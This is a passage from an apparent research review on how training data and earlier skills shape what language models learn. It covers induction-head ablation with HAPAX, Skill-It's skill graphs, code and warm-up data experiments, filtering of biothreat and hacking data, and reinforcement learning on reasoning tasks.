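Removing copying during training was difficult. Şahin and colleagues first penalised the attention pattern that induction heads use, but the models learned to copy anyway by attending to a neighbouring position. When the researchers instead reset any head that began to show the pattern, a 160-million-parameter model developed about three times as many such heads as an ordinary one. When they also reset the optimiser's record of recent updates to those heads, training stopped making progress.

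They then decided to remove the incentive to copy. Their method, HAPAX, is named after *hapax legomena*, words that occur only once in a text. It leaves a token out of the loss if the same pair of tokens has already appeared in the context:

$$\text{skip } x_j \text{ if } (x_{i-1}, x_i) = (x_{j-1}, x_j) \text{ for some } i < j$$

In "the cat sat because the cat", training doesn't reward the model for predicting the second "cat", because "the cat" has already appeared. The word stays in the text, so the model can still use it to predict later tokens. Training does reward the model for predicting a repeated word that follows a new word, such as the second "the", because an induction head would not predict it.

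Şahin and colleagues trained two models with 1 billion parameters, one normally and one with HAPAX, for 19,900 steps using the same settings as Pythia. HAPAX skipped 31.7% of the 41.7 billion training tokens. At the end of training, the HAPAX model was 66% less accurate than the ordinary model at continuing a repeated string of random tokens.

A control run skipped the same number of tokens at random. At step 5,000, the control model copied random strings with 93.5% accuracy, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model and 13.3% for the HAPAX model. The HAPAX model therefore copied poorly because of which tokens it skipped, not how many.

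The researchers then tested 34 few-shot tasks that generally require an answer the model can't find by copying, such as naming a capital, forming a plural or translating a word. Each prompt contained five examples. In some tasks, the same few answers come up repeatedly, so the correct one often appears in the examples by chance. In a second version of the test, the researchers therefore kept the correct answer out of the examples:

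| Tasks | Ordinary model | HAPAX | Ordinary model, answer kept out | HAPAX, answer kept out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing or counting letters (8) | 28.6% | 27.3% | 25.7% | 31.7% |
| Word forms and meanings (4) | 30.3% | 39.8% | 30.3% | 39.9% |
| General knowledge (11) | 18.1% | 18.8% | 12.4% | 21.4% |
| Translation (8) | 4.3% | 6.1% | 4.3% | 6.1% |
| Questions about whole sentences or passages (3) | 39.2% | 9.4% | 4.7% | 18.1% |
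| All 34 | 20.6% | 19.5% | 15.1% | 22.1% |

Overall accuracy was almost the same in the standard test, where HAPAX did significantly better on 13 tasks and significantly worse on nine. When the answer was kept out of the examples, it did better on 26 and worse on two.

Both models also began to improve at about the same point in training when the answer was kept out. If copying greatly helped models learn these skills, the HAPAX model should have started later. Function-vector heads still developed under HAPAX, and disabling them still reduced few-shot accuracy. This counts against a strong version of the stepping-stone conjecture, in which a model needs well-developed copying before it can form function-vector heads. In the grammar experiment, by contrast, models whose syntactic attention was suppressed throughout training never showed the usual jump in grammar scores.

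### How to read the two accuracy scores

Keeping the correct answer out of the examples gives an advantage to a model that copies less, so HAPAX's better result on this test doesn't necessarily mean that it is better at learning from examples. In a task where the model labels reviews as positive or negative, for instance, if the correct answer is "positive", all five examples must be labelled "negative", so copying a label gives the wrong answer. The ordinary model was correct on 2.7% of these prompts, compared with 64.6% in the standard test, although it could probably still judge reviews.

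The standard test has the opposite problem, because a model can sometimes succeed by copying a common answer. But reading the possible answers from the examples is a legitimate part of few-shot learning. HAPAX scored 17.4% on the standard review task, much less than a model would be expected to score by always choosing the same one of the two labels. Reduced copying therefore harmed a useful part of the skill.

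Tasks on word forms, word meanings and translation allow a fairer comparison because their scores hardly changed when the answer was kept out. Across those 12 tasks, average accuracy was about 17% with HAPAX and 13% without it. These tasks are the best evidence that a model can learn from examples without strong copying, though both models were poor at translation.

The HAPAX model usually did much worse than the ordinary model when the answer was in the prompt. When asked for the first of three listed words, the ordinary model was right 95% of the time and the HAPAX model 19%. This task involves copying, so the drop doesn't show that copying helps a model learn other tasks.

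### What the experiment leaves open

HAPAX reduced copying without eliminating it. In the ordinary model, 12 of the 128 heads at some point gave more than 80% of their attention to the token an induction head should find, compared with only one in the HAPAX model. Many of the HAPAX heads that still matched tokens no longer copied them. Six of the ten HAPAX heads that were best at matching made the matched token less likely, while two of the top ten did so in the ordinary model.

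HAPAX therefore weakened both matching and copying, but some matching remained. A function-vector head might still develop from a head that can find relevant earlier tokens, even if it never copies them. Yin and Steinhardt's first conjecture could be right in this weaker form.

Matching may be hard to remove completely because some of it is present almost from the start. Şahin and colleagues took the output of an early layer in the ordinary model at step 5,000, which included information about previous tokens, and inserted it into the untrained network. The highest matching score rose from 0.076 to 0.122, although none of the later heads had been trained. Those scores are low, but three of the heads that responded were also among the top five for matching at the end of ordinary training.

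A stricter version of HAPAX also skipped tokens that closely resembled earlier ones, such as the same word with a space in front. It skipped 52.5% of all tokens, and its accuracy at copying random strings was 89% lower than the ordinary model's. This time few-shot learning suffered, with accuracy of 10.9% in the standard test and 12.8% with the answer kept out. The researchers point out that such heavy skipping also removes useful training on other skills, but we would also expect the drop if few-shot learning needs a small amount of copying. Translation improved to 7.9%, which is hard to explain if all few-shot learning depends on copying.

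Another side effect could hide any harm from weaker copying, even in the main experiment. HAPAX averages the loss over the tokens it keeps, so each counts nearly 50% more than usual. This gives the model relatively more practice at predictions that copying can't make, which may improve few-shot performance enough to offset the harm. The random-skipping run can't rule this out, because it stopped at step 5,000, too early to compare final few-shot accuracy, and it kept the usual balance between tokens that copying can predict and those it can't.

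The detailed comparison also rests on one run of each kind. The confidence intervals account for the limited number of test questions but not for chance differences between training runs, so the gap between 19.5% and 20.6% could easily be due to the seed. Runs with two more seeds, using different hardware and numerical precision, showed the same general pattern over 18,000 steps. Few-shot accuracy with the answer kept out stayed below 3% until about step 3,000, then rose in both the ordinary and HAPAX models. Two larger models, with 2.8 billion parameters each, gave similar results. HAPAX scored 25.2% on the standard test and the ordinary model scored 23.0%. With the answer kept out, HAPAX scored 30.3% and the ordinary model 18.4%.

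Finally, the HAPAX model may have learned few-shot tasks in a different way from the ordinary model. Disabling the two strongest previous-token heads reduced the ordinary model's accuracy almost to zero but reduced the HAPAX model's accuracy less, so the ordinary model relied more on heads that also support copying. Copying might therefore have helped few-shot learning develop in the ordinary model, even though HAPAX models could learn it another way. If so, the other way was about as fast, since both models began to improve at similar times.

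### Making copying appear sooner

HAPAX can only discourage copying, but changing the weight of training tokens can also encourage it. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, estimated how a small change in the weight given to each token would affect each attention head. They write the relationship as

$$d\mu = \chi\, dh$$

Here $dh$ is a list of small changes to the weights of the training tokens, and $d\mu$ is the resulting change in measurements of the heads. The matrix $\chi$ contains the estimated effect of each token on each head. Researchers can use the equation in reverse, choosing the change they want in the heads and calculating which tokens to weight more or less.

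For induction heads, the calculation picked out tokens that complete a repeated sequence, such as the second appearance of a rare biological term. Wang and Murfet multiplied the weight of such tokens by 0, 1, 2 or 4 and trained four small models at each setting. Each model had 3 million parameters and two attention layers. A weight of 0 almost completely prevented induction heads from forming. Doubling or quadrupling the weight made them form sooner and match tokens more strongly. Models usually had one induction head at normal weight and often had three at quadruple weight.

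Wang and Murfet did not test few-shot tasks, so their results concern only how copying develops. Training a larger model under the same four settings could show whether few-shot learning responds to the amount of copying. If few-shot learning also appeared earlier when copying did, copying would look more like a facilitator, provided that the extra weight didn't help with the tasks directly. If few-shot learning appeared at the same time under all four settings, that would agree with HAPAX, and few-shot learning could still depend on something else that takes longer to develop.

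## Removing and reordering training data

HAPAX left repeated tokens in the text but did not reward the model for predicting them. Most experiments with data are cruder. Researchers leave out a whole kind of document, such as computer code, or move it to the start of training, then test what the model can do. This method works at any scale, and developers have to decide which documents to include and when anyway. But a model usually learns more than one skill from a document, so it is hard to tell which skill caused a change in the results.

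### What else changes along with the data

Suppose researchers want to know whether learning to program helps a model keep track of objects in a story, such as which box holds the keys after several moves. They run a data ablation, training one model on data that includes code and an otherwise matched model with other text in place of the code. The second model doesn't learn to program, but it also misses the English comments that explain code and a lot of practice with nested brackets. If it tracks objects less well than the first model, any of these losses could be the reason, and if it does better, the cause may be the replacement text.

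Some extra runs can narrow this down. These results are invented:

| Training data | Tokens | Programming | Tracking objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text and code | 100 billion | 70% | 60% |
| Text only | 90 billion | 5% | 52% |
| Text only, topped up with more text | 100 billion | 5% | 55% |
| Text and scrambled code | 100 billion | 8% | 56% |

The first two models differ by 8 points at tracking objects, but the second was also trained on fewer tokens. With equal token counts, the difference is 5 points. The scrambled code has the same words and symbols as the original in random order, so it serves as a control. Training on it recovers only 1 of the 5 points, which suggests that the other 4 depend on how code is organised.

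Researchers also need to test whether the model trained without code can program. If it can, perhaps because it learned from tutorials in the remaining text, a drop in object tracking would need some other explanation. They need several seeds to distinguish a difference of 4 points from chance. Even with these controls, the experiment measures the effect of everything that intact code teaches, including programming skill.

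### Skill-It

Chen, Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Skill-it! A data-driven skills framework for understanding and training language models*, made the first well-known attempt to map dependence between skills by changing the data. (This is a different Chen from the one who led the grammar study.) They define a skill by its data: a slice of data counts as a skill if training on part of it improves the model's performance on the rest. They then draw an arrow, or edge, from skill A to skill B if

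$$n(A \cup B) \le n(B)$$

Here $n(B)$ is the number of examples a model needs to learn B when all of them come from B, and $n(A \cup B)$ is the number it needs when they come from a mixture of A and B. The model has learned B when its loss on B falls to a chosen level.

If a model needs 10,000 examples to learn B from B alone, but only 8,000 from an even mixture of A and B, it has learned B from the mixture with 4,000 examples of B. The test is demanding because the examples of A must be at least as useful for learning B as the examples of B they replace. The model can also learn B without A, so A is a facilitator, though Chen and colleagues call it a prerequisite.

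In one test, LEGO, the model sees a chain such as "r = 1, y = not r, b = not y" and must give the value of one letter. Skill 3 is working out the third letter in the chain. A model with 125 million parameters reached the target loss on skill 3 in 36% fewer steps when it trained on an even mixture of skills 1, 2 and 3 than when it trained on skill 3 alone. Another test used Natural Instructions, a large collection of language tasks, with writing questions in Spanish as the target skill. Adding English question-writing and question-answering in both languages lowered the loss by 4%, although only a quarter of the examples came from the target skill.

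To estimate the full set of edges, researchers can train a model on each skill alone and on every pair of skills, which means 253 pairs for 23 skills. They can use less compute by training briefly on each skill alone and drawing an edge from A to B if training on A lowers the loss on B. This is a much weaker test because examples of A no longer take the place of examples of B, so the loss on B could fall just because the model learned the format of the answers.

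Skill-It then uses the edges to choose training data, updating the mixture as training goes on:

$$p_i^{\text{new}} \propto p_i \exp\Bigl(\eta \sum_j E_{ij} L_j\Bigr)$$

In this rule, $p_i$ is the share of examples that come from skill $i$, $L_j$ is the current loss on skill $j$, $E_{ij}$ is the strength of the edge from $i$ to $j$, and $\eta$ sets how quickly the shares change. Suppose A and B start with equal shares, A has a loss of 0.2 and B has a loss of 2. Each skill has an edge of strength 1 to itself, and $\eta$ is 0.5. A's share falls to 29% if there is no edge from A to B, but only to 40% if there is an edge of strength 0.5.

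The model therefore keeps getting many examples of A after it has nearly mastered A, as long as B is still difficult. These extra examples are useful if further practice at A keeps helping with B, but wasted if B only requires A to reach a certain level. The rule can't distinguish these cases because it treats the strength of each edge as fixed throughout training.

Skill-It did well on the artificial tasks, while the gains on natural language were smaller:

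| Target | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All five LEGO skills | Random sampling | Average accuracy about 37 points higher |
| 23 kinds of task in Natural Instructions | Random sampling | Average loss 3.2% lower |
| LEGO skill 3 | Training on the target alone | 38% fewer steps |
| Ones digit of a sum | Training on the target alone | 59% fewer steps |
| Detecting a writer's stance | Training on the target alone | Loss 13.6% lower |

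In the largest test, Chen and colleagues took a 3-billion-parameter model already trained on a trillion tokens and trained it further. The model scored higher after another billion tokens chosen by Skill-It than after another 3 billion sampled evenly from the same sources, but both scores were around 64% and less than a point apart. The mixture stayed fixed during this run, so the gain came from better proportions rather than a better order.

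### Slices of data are not skills

Their addition experiment shows how hard it is to interpret an edge. A model learned to give the ones digit of a sum in 32% fewer steps when the data also included questions about the tens digit, even though finding the ones digit doesn't require the tens digit. But to get the tens digit right, a model has to know whether the ones digits add up to ten or more, so those questions also give practice at adding ones. They also teach the model how to read the questions. Either effect could explain the edge, even if being able to give the tens digit doesn't itself help.

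An edge therefore shows that one set of data helps a model learn from another. Researchers can identify an edge without checking whether the model had acquired skill A by the time B improved. They could use a placebo here too, keeping A's questions but shuffling the answers so that the model could learn the format but not the skill. If B still improved as fast as it did with the correct answers, practice at A would not explain the benefit.

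The edges also depend on how researchers divide the data. Chen and colleagues found edges for 97% of possible links when they divided Alpaca, a set of instructions with answers, by type of instruction. They found edges for 43% when they divided Natural Instructions by kind of task, and for only 4% when they divided a collection of legal documents by source. A random division also produces nearly complete links, because every part is then a sample of the same material, so such links are not a sign of deep dependence. In the Alpaca case, sampling evenly across the types lowered the loss by only 0.007 compared with random sampling.

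### Computer code and reasoning

Researchers have most often run such experiments on code, because models trained on it seemed to reason better about unrelated topics. In *At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?* (2023), a 2.6-billion-parameter model trained on text and code did better on most reasoning tasks than a text-only model of the same size, and also better than one with 13 billion parameters. *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) lists many later studies that also report a benefit.

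The models compared in the 2023 paper were not well matched. Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024), in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, point out that the model with code was trained on about 42 billion tokens and the text-only models on about 26.5 billion. The models also differed in number of attention heads and some training settings.

Petty and colleagues designed a more careful experiment. They trained models with 374 million parameters on different proportions of code, with five seeds for each. In one set of runs they kept the total amount of data constant, so that code replaced text. In the other they kept the amount of text constant and added code. For a mixture that is half code, the comparisons look like this:

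| Run | Text tokens | Code tokens | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No code | 132 billion | 0 | 132 billion |
| Half code, same total | 66 billion | 66 billion | 132 billion |
| Half code, same amount of text | 132 billion | 132 billion | 264 billion |
| Text-only control | 264 billion | 0 | 264 billion |

The second run could do worse than the first because it had less text, even if code did no harm. The third could do better simply because it trained for longer, which is why they added the fourth.

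More code in the training data improved performance on arithmetic and on tasks whose answers have a formal structure. One such task is turning sentences like "A hedgehog ate the cake" into logical formulas, tested on new combinations of familiar words. But more code could harm performance on tasks that depend on grammar, word forms or factual knowledge, so it doesn't seem to improve a general reasoning ability that helps with everything.

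The experiment also doesn't show that programming skill caused the gains. Petty and colleagues left programming tasks out of their broad benchmark, so they measured the effect of including code in the training data. They also kept the English comments in the code, and they suspect that having an explanation next to the code it describes may be important.

Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal (2024), in *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models*, studied a narrower skill, tracking how the things mentioned in a text change. They compared base models with versions trained further on code or mathematics. The versions trained on large amounts of code did better, while further training on mathematics gave no consistent benefit. Mathematics is also highly structured, so it serves as a rough control, and the result suggests that extra training on structured material is not enough.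 However, the comparison with base models does not hold the total amount of data equal, because the code was added to the original training.

More recent results are just as mixed. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) varied the share of code in the training data between 25% and 45%. In models with a billion parameters, scores on two tests of physical common sense fell as the share rose, with correlations of −0.94 and −0.77. Scores on a test of social common sense tended to rise, with a weaker correlation of 0.51. The paper warns that such effects in small models may not carry over to larger ones.

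Written-out reasoning is a more obvious source of reasoning skill than code. *It's All Training* (2026) describes a 600-million-parameter model trained entirely on artificial questions, reasoning and answers. The researchers retrained it without the reasoning, keeping the seed and the number of tokens, training steps and distinct examples the same. Multiple-choice accuracy stayed at about 42%, and recall of facts hardly changed. But scores fell by 9 points on a truthfulness test and by 10 on questions about nuclear topics.

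Even in this close match, removing the reasoning makes the examples shorter, so the model must have gone through the questions and answers more often to use the same number of tokens. The extra repetition may have made up for part of what the model lost without the reasoning. The experiment also used only one seed, so smaller changes could be due to chance.

### Brackets before ordinary text

Instead of removing data, some researchers add a short warm-up before ordinary pretraining. As mentioned earlier, Baherwani and colleagues found that practice with nested brackets made models learn to complete repeated words sooner. Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025), in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, had already tested such warm-ups with more controls. They used four artificial languages:

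| Language | Example | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1-Dyck | `((()))` | Every bracket closes |
| k-Dyck | `([{}])` | Several kinds of bracket, each closing inside the last |
| k-Shuffle Dyck | `([{])}` | Several kinds of bracket, which may cross |
| ww | `123123` | The second half repeats the first |

A pair of brackets can enclose another pair, and linked words in a sentence can do the same. In "the keys that the man dropped are mine", "keys" and "are" enclose "man" and "dropped". Hu and colleagues expected a warm-up to help most if its language had this nested structure and a rule that transformers could learn well enough to apply to longer strings.

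The crossing brackets worked best. In models with 160 million parameters, 500 steps of training on brackets gave the largest benefit, and longer training on them helped less. A model with a billion parameters that first trained on about 30 million bracket tokens needed 1.10 billion tokens in total to reach the loss that an ordinary run reached after 1.63 billion, or 33% fewer. Each bracket token replaced roughly 17 tokens of text.

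In control runs, a warm-up on random digits was worse than no warm-up, so not just any extra training helps. A warm-up on ordinary text was less useful than one on crossing brackets. The team also generated imitation bracket strings with the same frequencies of single symbols, pairs or triples as the real ones, but without the rule that every bracket must close. The closer imitations did better than the cruder ones, but all of them did worse than the real strings, which shows that the rule itself contributes to the benefit.

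Hu and colleagues tested whether models reused what they had learned from matching brackets. Before training the models on text, they identified the half of the attention heads that mattered most for brackets. After that training, they disabled the other half. The remaining heads handled ordinary text and grammar better than random halves did, though not as well as the full network. The trained model therefore still relied on heads that had learned to match brackets. Because the researchers disabled heads only after training, the experiment doesn't show that the model needed those heads to learn grammar.

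The benefit may not come from learning to match brackets well, either. More practice should leave a model at least as good at matching brackets, yet beyond a certain point it made the model learn text less efficiently. Practice at copying whole strings, the fourth language, did not reduce the loss on text at any duration. Similarly, the copying snippets used by Sabry and Belz hardly improved learning from examples.

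*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) repeated the crossing-brackets warm-up with three seeds. The average score on a range of tasks rose by 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points, while ordinary runs differed from each other by only half a point. Scores on BLiMP, the grammar benchmark, changed by between −0.3 and +0.9 points, so grammar did not reliably improve. The paper attributes the benefit partly to better retrieval of earlier text, although in these runs retrieval improved with only two of the three seeds. Together with Baherwani and colleagues' result, this suggests that practice with brackets teaches models to find and reuse earlier tokens more than it teaches them sentence structure.

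### Logic before ordinary text

Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026), in *Logic Before Language*, tried a much longer run and a richer warm-up made up of logical derivations. For example, given "P implies Q" and "P", the model had to produce the next step, "Q". After about 2.5 billion tokens of this, they threw away the parts of the network specific to logical symbols, kept the layers in between, and trained on over 100 billion tokens of ordinary text. The benefits could come only from those layers, not from a shared vocabulary.

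They compared this model with three others of the same size, 254 million parameters. Two had a different warm-up of about the same length and one had none. The 17 tasks come from the set that Liu and colleagues used to study the implicit curriculum:

| Warm-up | Final perplexity on text | Average accuracy on 17 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.18 | 77.3% |
| Sorting and combining sets | 11.09 | 76.8% |
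| Brackets | 11.07 | 80.3% |
| Logical derivations | 11.07 | 87.4% |

The model with the logic warm-up reached an average of 80% after 36 billion fewer tokens of text than the model without one, or about 33.5 billion fewer counting the warm-up. Better prediction of text in general can't explain the whole advantage, because the bracket and logic models had the same perplexity but differed by 7 points on the tasks, and the sorting warm-up slightly improved perplexity without improving accuracy on the tasks.

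The figure of 36 billion is an uncertain estimate of the saving. The model without a warm-up finished at 77.3%, so it must have reached 80% at an earlier checkpoint, perhaps by luck, and then fallen back. Cheng and colleagues ran each full-length condition only once. They also excluded tasks on which no model reached 80%, and including those would probably have made the average difference smaller.

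The logic warm-up hardly affected BLiMP scores, which levelled off at about 80% for all four models within the first 25 billion tokens. The largest gains were in word forms, reading comprehension and tasks that combine several steps. Tasks with several steps have an obvious connection with logical derivations, but it isn't clear why logic should help a model form plurals. Cheng and colleagues found that the logic warm-up had a lasting effect on the network, whose internal activity varied along fewer directions than in the other models. A change like that could make many skills easier to learn, even if none of them depends on the ability to do logic.

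### Changing only the order

A warm-up changes both what a model learns from and when. Curriculum learning is closer to a test of order alone, since it takes a fixed set of examples and usually presents the easy ones first. Chen and colleagues included it as a comparison for Skill-It, along with the reverse order. They counted an example as easy if the pretrained model already had a low loss on it. These are the final losses for four of the 23 kinds of task, from an appendix to *Skill-it!* (2023), where lower is better:

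| Task | Random order | Easy first | Hard first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking an answer | 2.30 | 2.37 | 2.39 |
| Describing code in words | 0.25 | 0.20 | 1.10 |
| Understanding a question | 1.97 | 2.20 | 2.06 |
| Detecting toxic language | 3.11 | 3.50 | 3.06 |

Starting with easy examples was worse than random order on three of these four tasks. Starting with hard examples made the model much worse at describing code but slightly better at detecting toxic language. On LEGO, both orders gave good results for the last skill in the chain but worse results for the others.

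Some of the harm could come from uneven repetition rather than from the order itself. Both methods began with a small pool of examples and gradually added more, so the model trained on the first examples more often than the last.

A curriculum may help little when the data already contains easy and hard examples throughout. A model can learn A first and then B from the same mixture, as networks did with the staircase. Putting A's data first only avoids showing the model examples of B before they are useful, and it does harm if the model forgets A while training on B.

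Warm-ups are different because they add data, such as logical derivations, that ordinary text would not supply in any order. Timing may still matter, since the artificial data in *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity* helped most when it came first. Researchers could test how much of the logic warm-up's benefit depends on timing by spreading the same 2.5 billion tokens evenly through the run.

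### Removing knowledge about biological threats

Developers also remove data to keep a model from learning from it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters after removing most of the text related to biological threats from the training data. They used another language model to extract key terms from about 24,000 scientific papers. Their stronger filter removed any document that contained at least two of these terms. This excluded about 8% of the pretraining documents and 9% of those in a final stage of higher-quality text.

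The experiment has several of the controls described above. Every model trained on 550 billion tokens, so the filtered models repeated a little of the remaining data. In a milder version, a classifier checked each suspicious document in the final stage, and the team replaced the ones it rejected with harmless documents that contained the same terms. This kept the amount of scientific text about the same, which makes a general loss of scientific text a less likely explanation for any change.

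The team's main test was a set of multiple-choice questions on harmless facts related to biological threats. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on it, compared with 25% expected from guessing. To measure knowledge rather than this kind of shortcut, the team removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version in which the model never compares the options, and the filtered models scored no better than chance on that version.

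The filtered models showed no apparent loss in everyday common sense, understanding of longer passages or general knowledge outside biology. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of papers about the removed topics, the filtered models resisted relearning much better than models with safeguards added after pretraining. Such safeguards usually fail within a few hundred steps of further training, which suggests that the knowledge was still in the weights. Fine-tuning the filtered models on ordinary encyclopaedia text did not bring back any of the removed knowledge.

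Even though these models had learned to read and had plenty of other science in their data, they were slow to pick up the missing facts. However, the attempt to teach them these facts used 305 million tokens, less than 0.1% of the amount used in pretraining, and a longer attempt might succeed.

Filtering removed knowledge from the models, but they could still answer questions about a paper's abstract well when the researchers put it in the prompt. Finding answers in a passage is a general skill that the models could learn from text on any subject. Every combination of safeguards the team tried failed when a model was fine-tuned and then given the relevant passage along with the questions.

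In another part of the study, O'Brien and colleagues rewrote the papers to contain false information, expecting that training on them would make the models even less knowledgeable. Instead, it often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that text resembling biology writing helped the models guess. If so, a higher test score after adding data does not always mean that the model has learned the facts or skill being tested.

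### What remained of Kimi's hacking skill

Filtering had a much smaller effect on exploiting software flaws, a skill that combines many others. In October 2026, the Chinese AI company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Kimi announcement describes as the earlier K3 model with much more post-training, including reinforcement learning on hundreds of kinds of task. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot had noticed that the model's ability to exploit software flaws rose steadily as this training grew. The company traced the rise to security material in the midtraining data and security tasks in reinforcement learning. It removed both before the release but kept the general coding tasks.

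Moonshot tested the result on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model gets the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has to make the program run code of its choosing. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| K3 | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro without the filtering | 90.5% |
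| K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |

Extra training raised the score by 57 points without the filter and by 48 points with it, so about five-sixths of the improvement remained without the security data.

Models could make three attempts at each task, which makes the filter look slightly less effective than it was. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the scores would correspond to about 13% per attempt for K3, 54% for the unfiltered model and 43% for the released one. A little over 70% of the improvement would then have remained. This conversion is rough because real tasks differ in difficulty, but most of the improvement remained by either measure.

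The result probably differs from that of *Deep Ignorance* because the two filters removed different kinds of material. A fact about a particular virus may appear in only a few thousand documents, and a model trained without them has little chance of working it out. To exploit a flaw in a program, a model has to read unfamiliar code, notice where it goes wrong, predict how the program will behave and keep revising its attempt until it works. Ordinary programming and debugging give practice at all of these. If exploiting flaws consists largely of such skills, removing security data takes away some specialised knowledge but leaves most of the skills the model needs.

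Other explanations are possible. Moonshot filtered only the later stages, and K3 could already solve a third of the tasks, so the released model may have built on security knowledge from its original pretraining. The reinforcement learning may have made that knowledge easier to use without adding to it. The filter could also have missed relevant material, since reports of ordinary bugs and security flaws can look much alike. As Maier notes, the announcement gives no details of the data or computation, so it is hard to know how closely the two versions matched in other respects.

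Moonshot could separate some of these explanations by training two more versions of K3.1 Pro without the general coding tasks, one with the security data and one without it. Other training would have to replace the removed data so that the total amount of training stayed the same. If the version without either kind of data stayed close to K3's score, general coding practice would be the likely source of most of the remaining improvement. If that version still rose to around 80%, the improvement would have to come from something else, such as practice at long tasks of any kind. To find out how much depends on security knowledge learned before the extra training, the company would have to filter the original pretraining data and train the model again from the beginning.

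## Earlier skills and what reinforcement learning adds

Because a model learns from its own attempts in reinforcement learning, what it can already do affects what it learns next. GRPO, a common method, compares the scores of several attempts at the same problem:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

Here $r_i$ is the score of attempt $i$, $\bar{r}$ is the average score for that problem, and $s$ is the standard deviation of those scores. Training makes attempts with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely. If every attempt scores zero, none is better than average, and the model learns nothing from the problem.

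Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at each problem. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, 1.6% of problems produce at least one correct answer, and if the chance is 10%, 81% do. An earlier skill that raises the success rate from 0.1% to 10% therefore gives the model about 50 times as many problems to learn from, even if it helps in no other way.

This stage of training is also convenient for experiments, because researchers can take one pretrained model, teach a skill to some copies with a little fine-tuning, and then give every copy the same reinforcement learning. The fine-tuning may still change things besides that skill, but it takes little enough compute that researchers can repeat it with several controls.

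### Habits that help a model improve

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, trained two small models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on a number puzzle called Countdown. For example, a model could use 25, 30, 3 and 4 to reach a target of 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with similarly low scores and had the same 250 steps of reinforcement learning. Qwen finished at about 60% and Llama at about 30%.

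From around step 30 of reinforcement learning, Qwen's answers became much longer and more accurate as it increasingly checked its results (verification) and abandoned approaches that weren't working (backtracking). Gandhi and colleagues also looked for subgoal setting (breaking a problem into steps) and backward chaining (working back from the target). Qwen showed all four habits more often than Llama even before this training. But the two models also had different pretraining, so this comparison can't show that the habits caused the difference in their results.

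The team therefore fine-tuned Llama on example Countdown solutions and repeated the reinforcement learning:

| Llama's fine-tuning | Accuracy after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| None | About 30% |
| Examples with empty reasoning | 30–35% |
| Examples with placeholder text as long as real reasoning | 30–35% |
| Reasoning with all four habits | At least as good as Qwen |
| Reasoning with all four habits but wrong answers | Same as with correct answers |

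The placeholder text shows that longer answers alone don't help. Llama improved just as much from examples with wrong answers as from examples with correct ones, so the benefit must come from something in the examples other than how to solve Countdown.

Something other than the habits may also contribute. A failed attempt can still contain correct arithmetic and a sensible way of searching for an answer. For example, "8 × 35 is 280, which is too high" is a useful step even if the model never reaches the target.

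Gandhi and colleagues addressed much of this doubt with another experiment. They sorted general mathematical text into documents that showed the habits and documents that mostly didn't, then had a language model rewrite each set as 8.3 million tokens of questions, reasoning and answers. Llama improved about as much as Qwen during reinforcement learning after further pretraining on the set with the habits, but much less after further pretraining on the other set. The two sets may still have differed in other ways, such as the difficulty of the problems.

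Llama reached 30% with hardly any sign of the habits, so it could improve somewhat without them. The habits make improvement easier, but longer training would be needed to tell whether Llama needs them to reach 60%. It is also unclear which habits matter most. When Llama had learned all four, reinforcement learning strengthened verification and backtracking and weakened the other two. But every set of Countdown examples that taught any habits included backtracking, so the experiment can't show whether verification would have been enough without it.

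Backtracking is also part of one way to solve the puzzle, which is to try a combination, reject it and try another. Like addition in long multiplication, it can therefore be part of the skill and also make the skill easier to learn.

### Changing what came before

Gandhi and colleagues started from models whose pretraining data they couldn't control. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) instead trained models with 100 million parameters from scratch, using only artificial word problems. The same arithmetic could appear in a problem about animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. The number of arithmetic operations set the difficulty, and an answer counted as correct only if every step was right.

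In one experiment, the pretraining data contained problems of up to 20 operations in one setting and a varying share of problems of at most two operations in a second setting. Every model then had the same reinforcement learning on problems of up to 20 operations in both settings. The models failed to solve problems in the second setting if it had made up 0% or 0.1% of pretraining, but learned to solve even the hardest ones if it had made up 1%.

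Under this training, the model therefore needed some basic practice in the new setting before reinforcement learning could help. That practice was only 1% of the 10 billion pretraining tokens, but this is still 100 million tokens. Without this practice, the model would rarely have produced a correct answer in the new setting, so reinforcement learning would have had almost nothing to reinforce. Longer training, or partial credit for correct steps, might reduce the practice needed.

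Zhang and colleagues also kept pretraining fixed at problems of two to ten operations and varied the difficulty of the problems used in reinforcement learning. They measured accuracy on a single attempt and pass@128, the share of problems a model solves at least once in 128 attempts. On problems no harder than those in pretraining, reinforcement learning improved single-attempt accuracy but not pass@128, so it made the models more reliable at problems they could already solve.

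Practice on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the pretrained model could sometimes solve, had a larger effect. It raised pass@128 on those problems and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the pretrained model almost never solved. The gains were as high as 42%, but disappeared when the practice problems were too easy or too hard. As with the parity staircase, being able to solve problems at one level made the next level learnable.

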